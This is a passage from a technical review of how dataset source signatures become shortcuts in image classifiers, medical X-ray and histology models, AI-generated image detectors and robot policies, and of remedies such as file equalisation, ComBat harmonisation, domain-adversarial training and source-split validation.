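Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear. The original drop in accuracy averaged 11.7 points across the models. Reweighting the results to match the new frequencies reduced it to 5.7 points. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, one to 4.6 points and the other to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

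On the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the failed matching. The rest could reflect differences between individual workers, a change in how workers interpreted the task, or a real difference between the pictures. Tuning on the old test images could also have contributed.

A gap of 4.5 points in average selection frequency is probably too small to explain how Liu and He's classifier separated the two sets so well. The classifier probably used other differences between the sets, which may have little to do with the drop in accuracy. Researchers could check this by testing whether models make more mistakes on the ImageNetV2 pictures that the classifier identifies most easily.

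### Can separability predict the loss?

A reliable prediction would be useful, because dataset classification needs no object labels for the new images. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this idea on networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the distance between ImageNet and each new test set in several ways, including how well a classifier could tell the two apart. They used artificially altered images to learn how each measure relates to the drop in accuracy, then tried to predict the drop on naturally different sets, including ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches.

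The common distance measures were not reliable predictors for the natural sets. A better predictor was the drop in the network's average confidence in its answers from the old images to the new ones. This makes sense because confidence responds to changes that affect the network, whereas a separate dataset classifier can use changes the network ignores.

Distance can predict accuracy well in more controlled settings. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) reports a rank correlation of about −0.91 between Fréchet distance and accuracy. *Control+Shift* (2024) reports that accuracy fell almost in a straight line as generated images moved further from the training images, but the same increase in distance reduced accuracy less for networks trained with data augmentation.

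In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) measured identifiability and transfer on the same heart ultrasound datasets. They trained networks to outline the left ventricle, tested them on six datasets, and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. A network trained on the CAMUS dataset and another trained on EchoNet-Dynamic each scored about 0.93 on their own dataset. But the CAMUS network scored only 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, and the EchoNet-Dynamic network scored 0.789 on CAMUS.

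Cropping every image to the fan-shaped area of the scan greatly improved some of the worst results. One network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic rose from 0.296 to 0.777. But a simple classifier could still identify the dataset almost perfectly after cropping, with scores between 0.951 and 0.971. Cropping had removed a difference that harmed the network, while many differences that identified the dataset remained. Elyasi and colleagues conclude that how easily datasets can be told apart is related to how well a model transfers between them, but that the two are not equivalent.

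More specific measurements predicted the loss moderately well. A model based on many image features explained about 61% of the variation in the loss for dataset pairs it had not been fitted to. The most useful features included the distance from a new image to similar training images and the position of the ventricle in the frame.

The direction of transfer may depend partly on how hard each dataset is. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) measures how clearly categories separate within each dataset, rather than how clearly the datasets separate from one another. Transfer tended to work better from a dataset with overlapping categories to one with distinct categories than in the reverse direction. After the networks were adapted to the new dataset, the difference in separation between two datasets correlated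 at −0.932 with the difference in performance between the two directions. The study used few datasets, though, and the link between a training dataset's overlap and its transfer was weaker without adaptation.

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) also reports large losses and strong asymmetry, even when the test includes only objects that both datasets label. The paper suggests that driving datasets have stronger signatures because their viewpoints are limited. It also names labelling rules and typical object size as possible causes. Transfer scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

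## When does a source signature become a shortcut?

A source signature becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not where people later use the model. This usually happens when researchers pool data from several sources, the label is more common in some sources than in others, and a network can easily tell the sources apart. Networks trained on such data have partly learned to recognise hospitals instead of pneumonia, JPEG compression instead of AI-generated images, and camera angles instead of written instructions.

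### Two hospitals

Suppose researchers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 40% of patients have a disease, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% do. A model that can recognise only the hospital gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one.

Medical researchers often measure such a model by its area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 450 ill patients and 1,550 healthy ones here form 697,500 possible pairs.

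| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 380,000 | correct |
| B | A | 30,000 | wrong |
| A | A | 240,000 | tie |
| B | B | 47,500 | tie |

The AUC is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or about 0.75. Within either hospital, all the patients have the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. A doctor at hospital A already knows which hospital the patient is in, so she learns nothing new from the score.

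The signature can also inflate the score of a model that has some real predictive ability. Suppose a model ranks patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.70 but places every patient from hospital A above every patient from hospital B. Its AUC on the pooled data is 0.83.

For a model that uses only the hospital, and recognises both hospitals equally well, the calculation reduces to

AUC = 1/2 + (a − b) × (2 × accuracy − 1) / 2

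where a is the share of ill patients who come from A (89%), b is the share of healthy patients who come from A (39%), and accuracy is how often the model recognises the hospital correctly. Dataset classification measures only the accuracy. If the model recognised the hospital 80% of the time, its AUC would be 0.65. If a and b were equal, its AUC would be 0.50 however well it recognised the hospital.

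A patient's hospital is a sensible guide to their risk as long as the model is used at the same two hospitals and their disease rates stay the same. It misleads when the rates change, when the model is used at a third hospital, or when someone takes the 0.75 as evidence that the model can read X-rays.

### Pneumonia detectors

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this situation in a set of 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned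 pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The small metal tokens that mark a patient's left or right side were especially useful for this, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

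They then trained networks to detect pneumonia. The table gives the AUC on new images.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's images. In roughly three quarters of the pooled pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the two patients come from different hospitals. The published figures imply that the network ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, the same share that ranking by hospital would get right.

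The pooled score therefore exaggerates the network's skill, but pooling didn't clearly make it worse elsewhere. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three networks, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. The values in the hospital-only column follow from the formula above.

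| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on the same hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training set, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital's signature. All four networks trained on unequal rates also did worse in Indiana than the one trained on equal rates, but these differences are less certain because each Indiana score has a margin of error of about 0.09. In the most extreme training sets, almost all the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, which could have lowered the Indiana scores even if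 the networks had not used the signature.

A single hospital can contain several sources too. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% for the inpatients and 32.8% for the emergency patients, but the signature was nearly useless as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. More than 90% of these X-rays came from inpatients, so ranking them by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

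### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many researchers took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. The disease rate was therefore 100% in one source and 0% in the other. A model that recognised the source of each image would have an AUC of 1 without detecting any sign of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

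They built a dataset of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built another from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that more similar sources would offer fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on images from it and badly on images from the first. The positive Spanish images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from one, and the two collections covered different periods.

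DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models transferred no better. The positive images taken from publications might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but the gap remained after the researchers relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They also looked for the cues the networks used. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows, and the markers for left and right. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. A marker can therefore strongly influence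 a prediction, but we can't tell from a single pair how often it decides the answer.

Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still do so at new hospitals. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, using it raises a network's score at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they inferred this rather than measuring it directly.

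Hiding the lungs tests for a shortcut more directly. *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* describes networks trained on Qata-COV19, another set of COVID-19 X-rays, with the lungs removed or covered by boxes. Their AUC stayed above 0.99, but hiding the lungs greatly reduced performance on BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive Spanish images. A network trained on whole BIMCV images also worked on Qata-COV19, whereas one trained on Qata-COV19 failed on BIMCV. The near-perfect score on Qata-COV19 was therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the lower score on BIMCV.

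Whether a source signature becomes a shortcut seems to depend more on how people assemble the dataset than on how many hospitals contribute. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports tests with networks designed to detect one shortcut at a time. In COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, the tests could separate positive from negative images by differences in sharpness and contrast. They found no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals curated, even though two of those came from several institutions.

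The practical damage was probably small. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, several hospitals had installed one of these models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. Most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

Programs meant to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images have the same problem, because the two classes nearly always come from different sources. The shortcut is also harder to separate from the real task. A program that recognises cows can safely ignore compression, but a detector of generated images has to look for faint traces in the pixels, and compression also leaves such traces.

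GenImage, a large collection for training and testing these detectors, shows how the sources can differ. Its real pictures are ImageNet's JPEG files, which vary in size and mostly have a quality setting of 96. Its generated pictures are lossless PNG files from eight generators, each of which produces a single size between 128 and 1,024 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues, in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors trained on GenImage were using compression. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, which is barely visible, average accuracy across the generators was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors were labelling compressed fakes as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying the generators' traces, so the researchers also tested real photographs of faces that were published uncompressed. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney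 classified 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and to 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator's traces to destroy, so the compression itself must have made the detector more likely to classify them as real.

Image size also affected the detectors, which did worse on real photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. For example, a detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images handled most real photographs well but made more mistakes on very small ones.

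The researchers then trained detectors on real and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes. They did this for three generators that produce 512-pixel images, and tested each detector on all eight generators. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, even though matching had cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. However, for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points on Wukong, another generator of 512-pixel images. The earlier detectors had probably done well on Wukong partly because they recognised the image size.

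The improvement on other generators is surprising because GenImage's generated images were all uncompressed, so the shortcut should have worked on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that some generators learn to reproduce the JPEG traces in their own training data. A biased detector may then learn to distinguish real compression traces from one generator's version of them, which doesn't carry over to other generators.

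### How newer detectors fare

Researchers now often correct GenImage's compression before testing on it. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced a corrected subset of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes compressing the generated images at quality 96 as established practice.

Some detectors do well under these conditions. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 12.4% on the corrected GenImage. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a detector retrained only on PNG files. It remained accurate on PNG files and on JPEGs at quality 95 and 75, so it can't have depended on a difference in format between the real and generated training files.

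Giving both classes the same format may not be enough to prevent a shortcut. Chen and colleagues examined images that an autoencoder had made by rebuilding real photographs. The two versions look almost identical, but the rebuilt ones contain more fine detail, probably because JPEG compression had weakened it in the originals. An existing detector flagged 93% of the rebuilt images as generated, but far fewer after the researchers removed some of the finest detail. They conclude that the detector was using the amount of detail as a shortcut. However, that detail could also include real traces of the autoencoder, which a detector should use.

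In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested the effect of compression by creating the bias themselves. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, then measured how compressing a test image changed each detector's estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the image was generated. The table gives the average change over a range of quality settings.

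| Compressed images in training | Change for real test images | Change for generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| both classes, at random quality | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| real images only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The detectors had learned to treat compression as a sign of whichever class had been compressed during training. Ricker and colleagues then tested six detectors published between 2023 and 2025, using compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. None was entirely unbiased, though one was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression. Another, AIDE, classified more images as real as compression got stronger, yet its accuracy rose in one test, so measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The researchers didn't retrain these six detectors, so an imbalance in the training data is only the likely cause. Some may instead have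 reacted unpredictably to types of processing that were absent from their training data.

A biased test set can also mislead researchers about a detector that was never trained on real and generated examples. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the test images were compressed, but half of this improvement disappeared once all the images started from the same JPEG quality. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same after this correction.

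Such collections are still in use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of real and generated faces and examines 250 files from each class. All the real files examined shared one JPEG quantisation table, and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could separate them from the file headers alone. Detectors that did well on this set failed on screenshots, which have all gone through the same rescaling and compression. They may have failed because the compression cue was gone or because they couldn't handle a new kind of image, and the experiment can't show which.

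### Robot policies

The labels in a pooled dataset can be movements instead of categories. A generalist robot policy, for example, is a network that takes camera images and usually a written instruction, and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Many of these policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million episodes that different teams recorded separately. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that scenes and camera angles varied little within each one and hardly overlapped between them. The camera image therefore reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from, which narrows down the task.

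In a simulation, the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, here on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the camera angle and the task are related. Suppose that there are two sub-datasets of equal size with no angles or tasks in common, and that angle and task are independent within each. Then:

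1. Either the angle or the task is enough to identify the sub-dataset, and they have nothing else in common. Their mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit.
2. The entropy of the task is 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, plus the average entropy of the tasks within a sub-dataset. The same is true of the angle.
3. The normalised mutual information therefore comes to 4 / (4 + C), where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets.

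With one angle and one task per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle completely determines the task. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each sub-dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3, but the mutual information is still 1 bit. The angle still identifies the sub-dataset just as reliably, and variety helps only because the angle no longer determines which of the four tasks to do.

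Sharing angles and tasks between the sub-datasets can break the link between angle and task. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the measure that falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same angles and tasks. This limit can't be right in general, because it also matters how often each sub-dataset uses each angle and task. Suppose two teams use the same two angles and the same two tasks, but one team uses the first angle and the first task 90% of the time each, and the other team uses them 10% of the time each. Guessing the task from the angle would then be correct in 82% of the pooled episodes.

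Their experiments in simulation support the main idea. They trained policies on two sets that paired different camera angles with different object positions, then tested them with the pairings reversed. More variety within the sets and smaller gaps between them generally reduced the shortcut. But when they increased the number of angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate fell to zero, because the extra angles had made the camera angle a better predictor of the task.

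They also tested a real robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two instructions, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, it succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had seen from that angle in training. They then added recordings of a third object, filmed from both angles. The success rate rose to 75%, and the score for shortcut behaviour, which people assigned by watching the robot, fell from 0.6 to 0. The new recordings also gave π0 more training data, but more data alone would not obviously stop it from following the camera angle.

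### Setting the correlation by hand

Stojnić and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the condition, varying the correlation between a trace and the label while keeping the pictures the same. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of ImageNet's thousand categories. They then recompressed each training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0% the setting is unrelated to the category, and at p = 100% it narrows the choice to about 45 categories.

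The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version and examined it with the tests that Ramos and colleagues had developed for processing traces. As p increased, the network's outputs revealed more about an image's compression, and compression interfered more with recognising what the image showed. A weak correlation between category and compression caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, but a strong one caused a significant loss. When the test images had the same correlation, accuracy rose instead, so testing only on such images would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

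Even at p = 100%, a network that used only the compression setting would classify about 2% of images correctly. A cue that is far from sufficient on its own can therefore become a harmful shortcut if it makes the rest of the task easier.

Although only compression was linked to the categories, the network's outputs also increasingly revealed how an image had been resized and which company had made the camera. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the network had become sensitive to low-level signals in general. Two vision transformers gave similar results, as did a version of the experiment that linked the categories to resizing.

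Natural correlations are much weaker than most of these artificial ones. Stojnić and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly linked. In their experiment, it is roughly equal to p. Between compression and category, it was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, and 0.067 in the larger version, which has about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces, but they had also seen many more images and categories, so the stronger correlation may not be the reason.

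For cameras, the researchers used about 40 million captioned web images with records of the camera settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They selected three training sets of 6.4 million images, in which the correlation between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The network trained on the set with the strongest correlation was the most easily misled by the type of camera and the worst at recognising content. This comparison is less controlled than the one with compression, because each set contained different pictures.

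### When the signature is unrelated to the label

Training doesn't reward a model for using a signature that is unrelated to the label, however easy the signature is to detect. At p = 0, Stojnić and colleagues' training images still had 22 different compression settings, but the network's outputs predicted the setting only slightly better than chance. Similarly, when pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH, Zech and colleagues' network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, although the two hospitals' X-rays were still just as easy to tell apart.

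This can work even if the network detects the signature. Stojnić and colleagues examined the layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The early layers revealed a good deal about compression, but the deeper layers, which the network uses to recognise objects, revealed less. In a network trained with a strong correlation, the deeper layers revealed more than the early ones.

The signature has to be unrelated to everything the training rewards, which may include more than the labels. DINOv2, for example, trains without labels, but a compression trace shared by two altered views of a picture can help it match them. This may be why self-supervised networks still keep some traces.

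Equal label rates across sources also do not completely rule out a shortcut. Hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia can contain departments with very different rates, and a network may be able to recognise the department.

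## How can signatures be removed or made harmless?

Researchers can often weaken a dataset's signature, but they rarely remove it completely, and some methods also remove information the model needs. It is usually easier to make the signature harmless by giving every source the same mix of labels, so that a model gains little from recognising the source. If all the examples of one label come from a single source, no method can separate the label from the source without more data or further assumptions.

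### Equalising the files

The simplest remedy is to give every source's files the same format, compression and size. This helped with detectors of AI-generated images. It only works on the properties that someone thought to equalise, and converted files can retain traces of their earlier state.

Equalising one property may also just make a classifier switch to another, as in Saleknia and Sabokrou's "Whac-a-Mole" argument. Besides aspect ratio, they suggest traces of web scraping or EXIF metadata (the camera information stored in an image file) as possible next cues, but they didn't test these, and a network that receives only pixels can't read EXIF metadata. The general argument is still plausible, and slides of tumour tissue provide some evidence for it.

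Laboratories examine tumours by staining and scanning thin slices of tissue, and the stains and scanners vary between hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides of six types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals. They trained networks to recognise the hospital, and the average area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623.

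The researchers then tried stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard. The AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method, including conversion to greyscale. Normalisation reduced some of the colour differences between hospitals but had little effect on differences in texture. Howard and colleagues advise against equalising texture as well, because it is closely related to the biology of the tumour.

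Normalisation didn't fully remove even a difference in stain. In a simulation, the researchers artificially changed the staining of 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and its AUC was still 0.934 after the most effective normalisation.

### Modelling each dataset's bias

Another approach is to leave the images alone and let the model account for where each one came from. Khosla and colleagues did this with linear classifiers. The weights for dataset i are

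wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

where w is a set of weights shared by all the datasets and Δᵢ is a correction for dataset i. Training chooses w and the corrections together to minimise

½‖w‖² + (r/2) Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ × (loss of w on all images) + C₂ × (loss of each wᵢ on its own dataset)

The loss penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. The first two terms keep the weights and corrections small. A very large r pushes the corrections towards zero, while r = 0 lets each dataset have independent weights. The C₁ term makes the shared weights useful by themselves, because the model has no correction for a dataset it has never seen.

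Khosla and colleagues tested this on five kinds of object in four datasets, training on three and testing on the fourth. They compared the shared weights with an ordinary classifier trained on the same pooled images. The shared weights raised average precision by 2.8 points for deciding whether an image contained the object, but by only 0.7 points for locating it. On the first task, they did better in 24 of 25 comparisons, which apparently include averages, because five objects and four datasets make only 20 combinations.

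The corrections seemed to capture the datasets' signatures. Khosla and colleagues used them to identify which dataset pictures of cars and people came from, though they had not trained the corrections for this task. In seven of eight cases, a dataset's own correction picked out its pictures better than the other datasets' corrections did.

Tommasi and colleagues found that the method worked poorly with features from a neural network. It also isn't designed to prevent shortcuts. The shared weights have to classify all the pooled images, so if an image's source predicts its label, using the signature still lowers their loss.

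### Harmonising brain scans

Medical researchers often correct the measurements from each hospital before pooling them, a step they call harmonisation. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) tested several methods on data from 17 collections of brain scans, using measurements of the volume and thickness of parts of the brain rather than the images themselves.

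Before harmonisation, a classifier identified the right collection for 71.5% of healthy people, compared with 7.8% expected by chance given the collections' unequal sizes. Some of this accuracy reflects real differences in the age groups the collections cover. A classifier given only each person's age and sex scored 37.9%.

The simplest correction is the Z-score. For each measurement, it subtracts the site's average and divides by the site's standard deviation. But this can erase real differences. If one site scanned only young people and another only old people, both would have the same average afterwards, and the effects of ageing would disappear from the comparison.

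A method called ComBat can avoid this by taking age and sex into account:

harmonised value = (measurement − expected value − site shift) / site scale + expected value

The expected value is the average for people of that age and sex. The site shift is how far the site's measurements tend to lie above or below the expected value, and the site scale is how widely they vary. Wachinger and colleagues also tried an extended version that removes a pattern of variation shared by many brain measurements. The table shows the results for volumes alone.

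| Harmonisation | Accuracy at naming the collection | Link between brain volumes and age |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69% | present |
| Z-score | 43% | almost gone |
| ComBat, using only the site | 42% | almost gone |
| ComBat, keeping age and sex | 50% | little changed |
| extended ComBat | 45% | stronger |

The two methods with the lowest accuracy also destroyed the information about age, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that harmonisation has worked. The stronger link in the last row comes partly from the formula itself, which removes other variation and then adds the estimated effect of age back at full strength.

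None of the methods reduced accuracy to 37.9%. Z-scores still allowed 43% accuracy, even though they had lost nearly all the information about age. Harmonisation was still useful. When Wachinger and colleagues trained a model to predict age and tested it on a collection left out of training, ComBat significantly reduced the error. However, ComBat has to estimate a shift and a scale for each site, so it can't correct the first scan from a new hospital.

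### Hiding the source from the network

Domain-adversarial training tries to make a network's features useless for naming the dataset. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses these numbers to say what the image shows, and a dataset classifier uses the same numbers to say which dataset it came from. The objective is

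E = label loss − c × dataset loss

where each loss is low when the corresponding part gives good answers, and c sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to make E small. It adjusts the dataset classifier to make E large, which means making its own loss small. The extractor therefore has to find features that help with the label but mislead the dataset classifier.

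Ganin and colleagues achieve this with a small addition to ordinary training. A neural network learns by working backwards from the loss and calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They insert a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the dataset classifier:

1. On the way forward, the layer passes the features on unchanged, and the dataset classifier tries to name the dataset.
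2. On the way back, the dataset classifier receives the normal gradient and improves.
3. The layer multiplies the gradient by −1 before it reaches the extractor, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes the dataset classifier worse.

With θ for the extractor's parameters and μ for the size of each step, the update is

θ ← θ − μ (∂(label loss)/∂θ − c × ∂(dataset loss)/∂θ)

Ganin and colleagues raised c gradually from 0 to 1 because the dataset classifier gives unreliable signals early in training. The method needs labels for only one of the datasets. The table shows accuracy on the dataset without labels, and the last column shows the accuracy a network could reach if it were trained with those labels.

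| Labelled dataset | Unlabelled dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with the missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | MNIST digits blended with photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| computer-generated numbers | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| computer-generated road signs | photographed road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

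The method failed to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed around 25%. SVHN is much more varied than MNIST, and a network trained only on MNIST produced very different features for the two datasets.

### When hiding the source does harm

Forcing the features to ignore the source can make a model worse if the sources have different label rates. In the earlier example, 40% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B have the disease. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any model that uses them must diagnose the same share of patients, p, at each.

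At hospital A, the model's error rate is at least the difference between p and 40%, because a model that diagnoses too many or too few patients must make at least as many errors as the excess or shortfall. At hospital B, it is at least the difference between p and 5%. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 35 percentage points, whatever p is, even if the disease is easy to see on the original X-rays. An accurate model would have to diagnose more patients at A, so its diagnoses would give a clue about which hospital a patient attended.

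Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general limit:

sum of the two error rates ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The limit applies whenever the labels differ more than the features do. For the two hospitals with perfectly hidden sources, it is about 0.07, much weaker than 0.35, but it also covers features that hide the source imperfectly.

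Equal label rates don't guarantee success either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, each image is a single number. The first dataset covers −1 to 0, with positive examples above −½. The second covers 1 to 2, with positive examples below 1½. Half of each dataset is positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" labels every image correctly. If a network hides the source by adding 1 to every number in the first dataset and subtracting 1 from every number in the second, both datasets cover 0 to 1, but the positive examples are in the upper half of the first and the lower half of the second. Any rule that labels a number correctly for one dataset then mislabels it for the other.

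Zhao and colleagues also ran adversarial training on three sets of digits with different label rates. Accuracy on the unlabelled dataset rose quickly, then slowly declined while accuracy on the labelled training images kept improving. They attribute the decline to the difference in label rates, but overfitting to the labelled dataset could also have caused it. Ganin and colleagues saw a slight decline of this kind on another set of images, and a larger one when they trained without the dataset classifier.

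*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a 2020 paper, describes such methods as "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ. One alternative is to match the features within each label, so that ill patients from A resemble ill patients from B, and likewise for healthy patients. The overall distributions can still differ as much as the disease rates do. Matching within labels requires labels from both hospitals, or at least good guesses at them.

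### Splitting by source

If researchers can't remove a signature, they can at least stop it from inflating the test score by never training and testing on the same source. Howard and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test set. In their version, all of a hospital's patients stay in one group, and an optimisation program groups the hospitals so that the feature of interest is about equally common in each group.

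Researchers trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours. Keeping each hospital's images in the same cross-validation fold lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict under ordinary cross-validation.

| Feature | Cancer | Ordinary split | Split by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| genetic ancestry | breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
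| genetic ancestry | colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| mutation in the RHOA gene | head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| three years without progression | squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| mucinous tumour type | colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade and the main types of breast cancer, changed little, as one would expect if the networks had used hospital signatures mostly for features that are hard to see.

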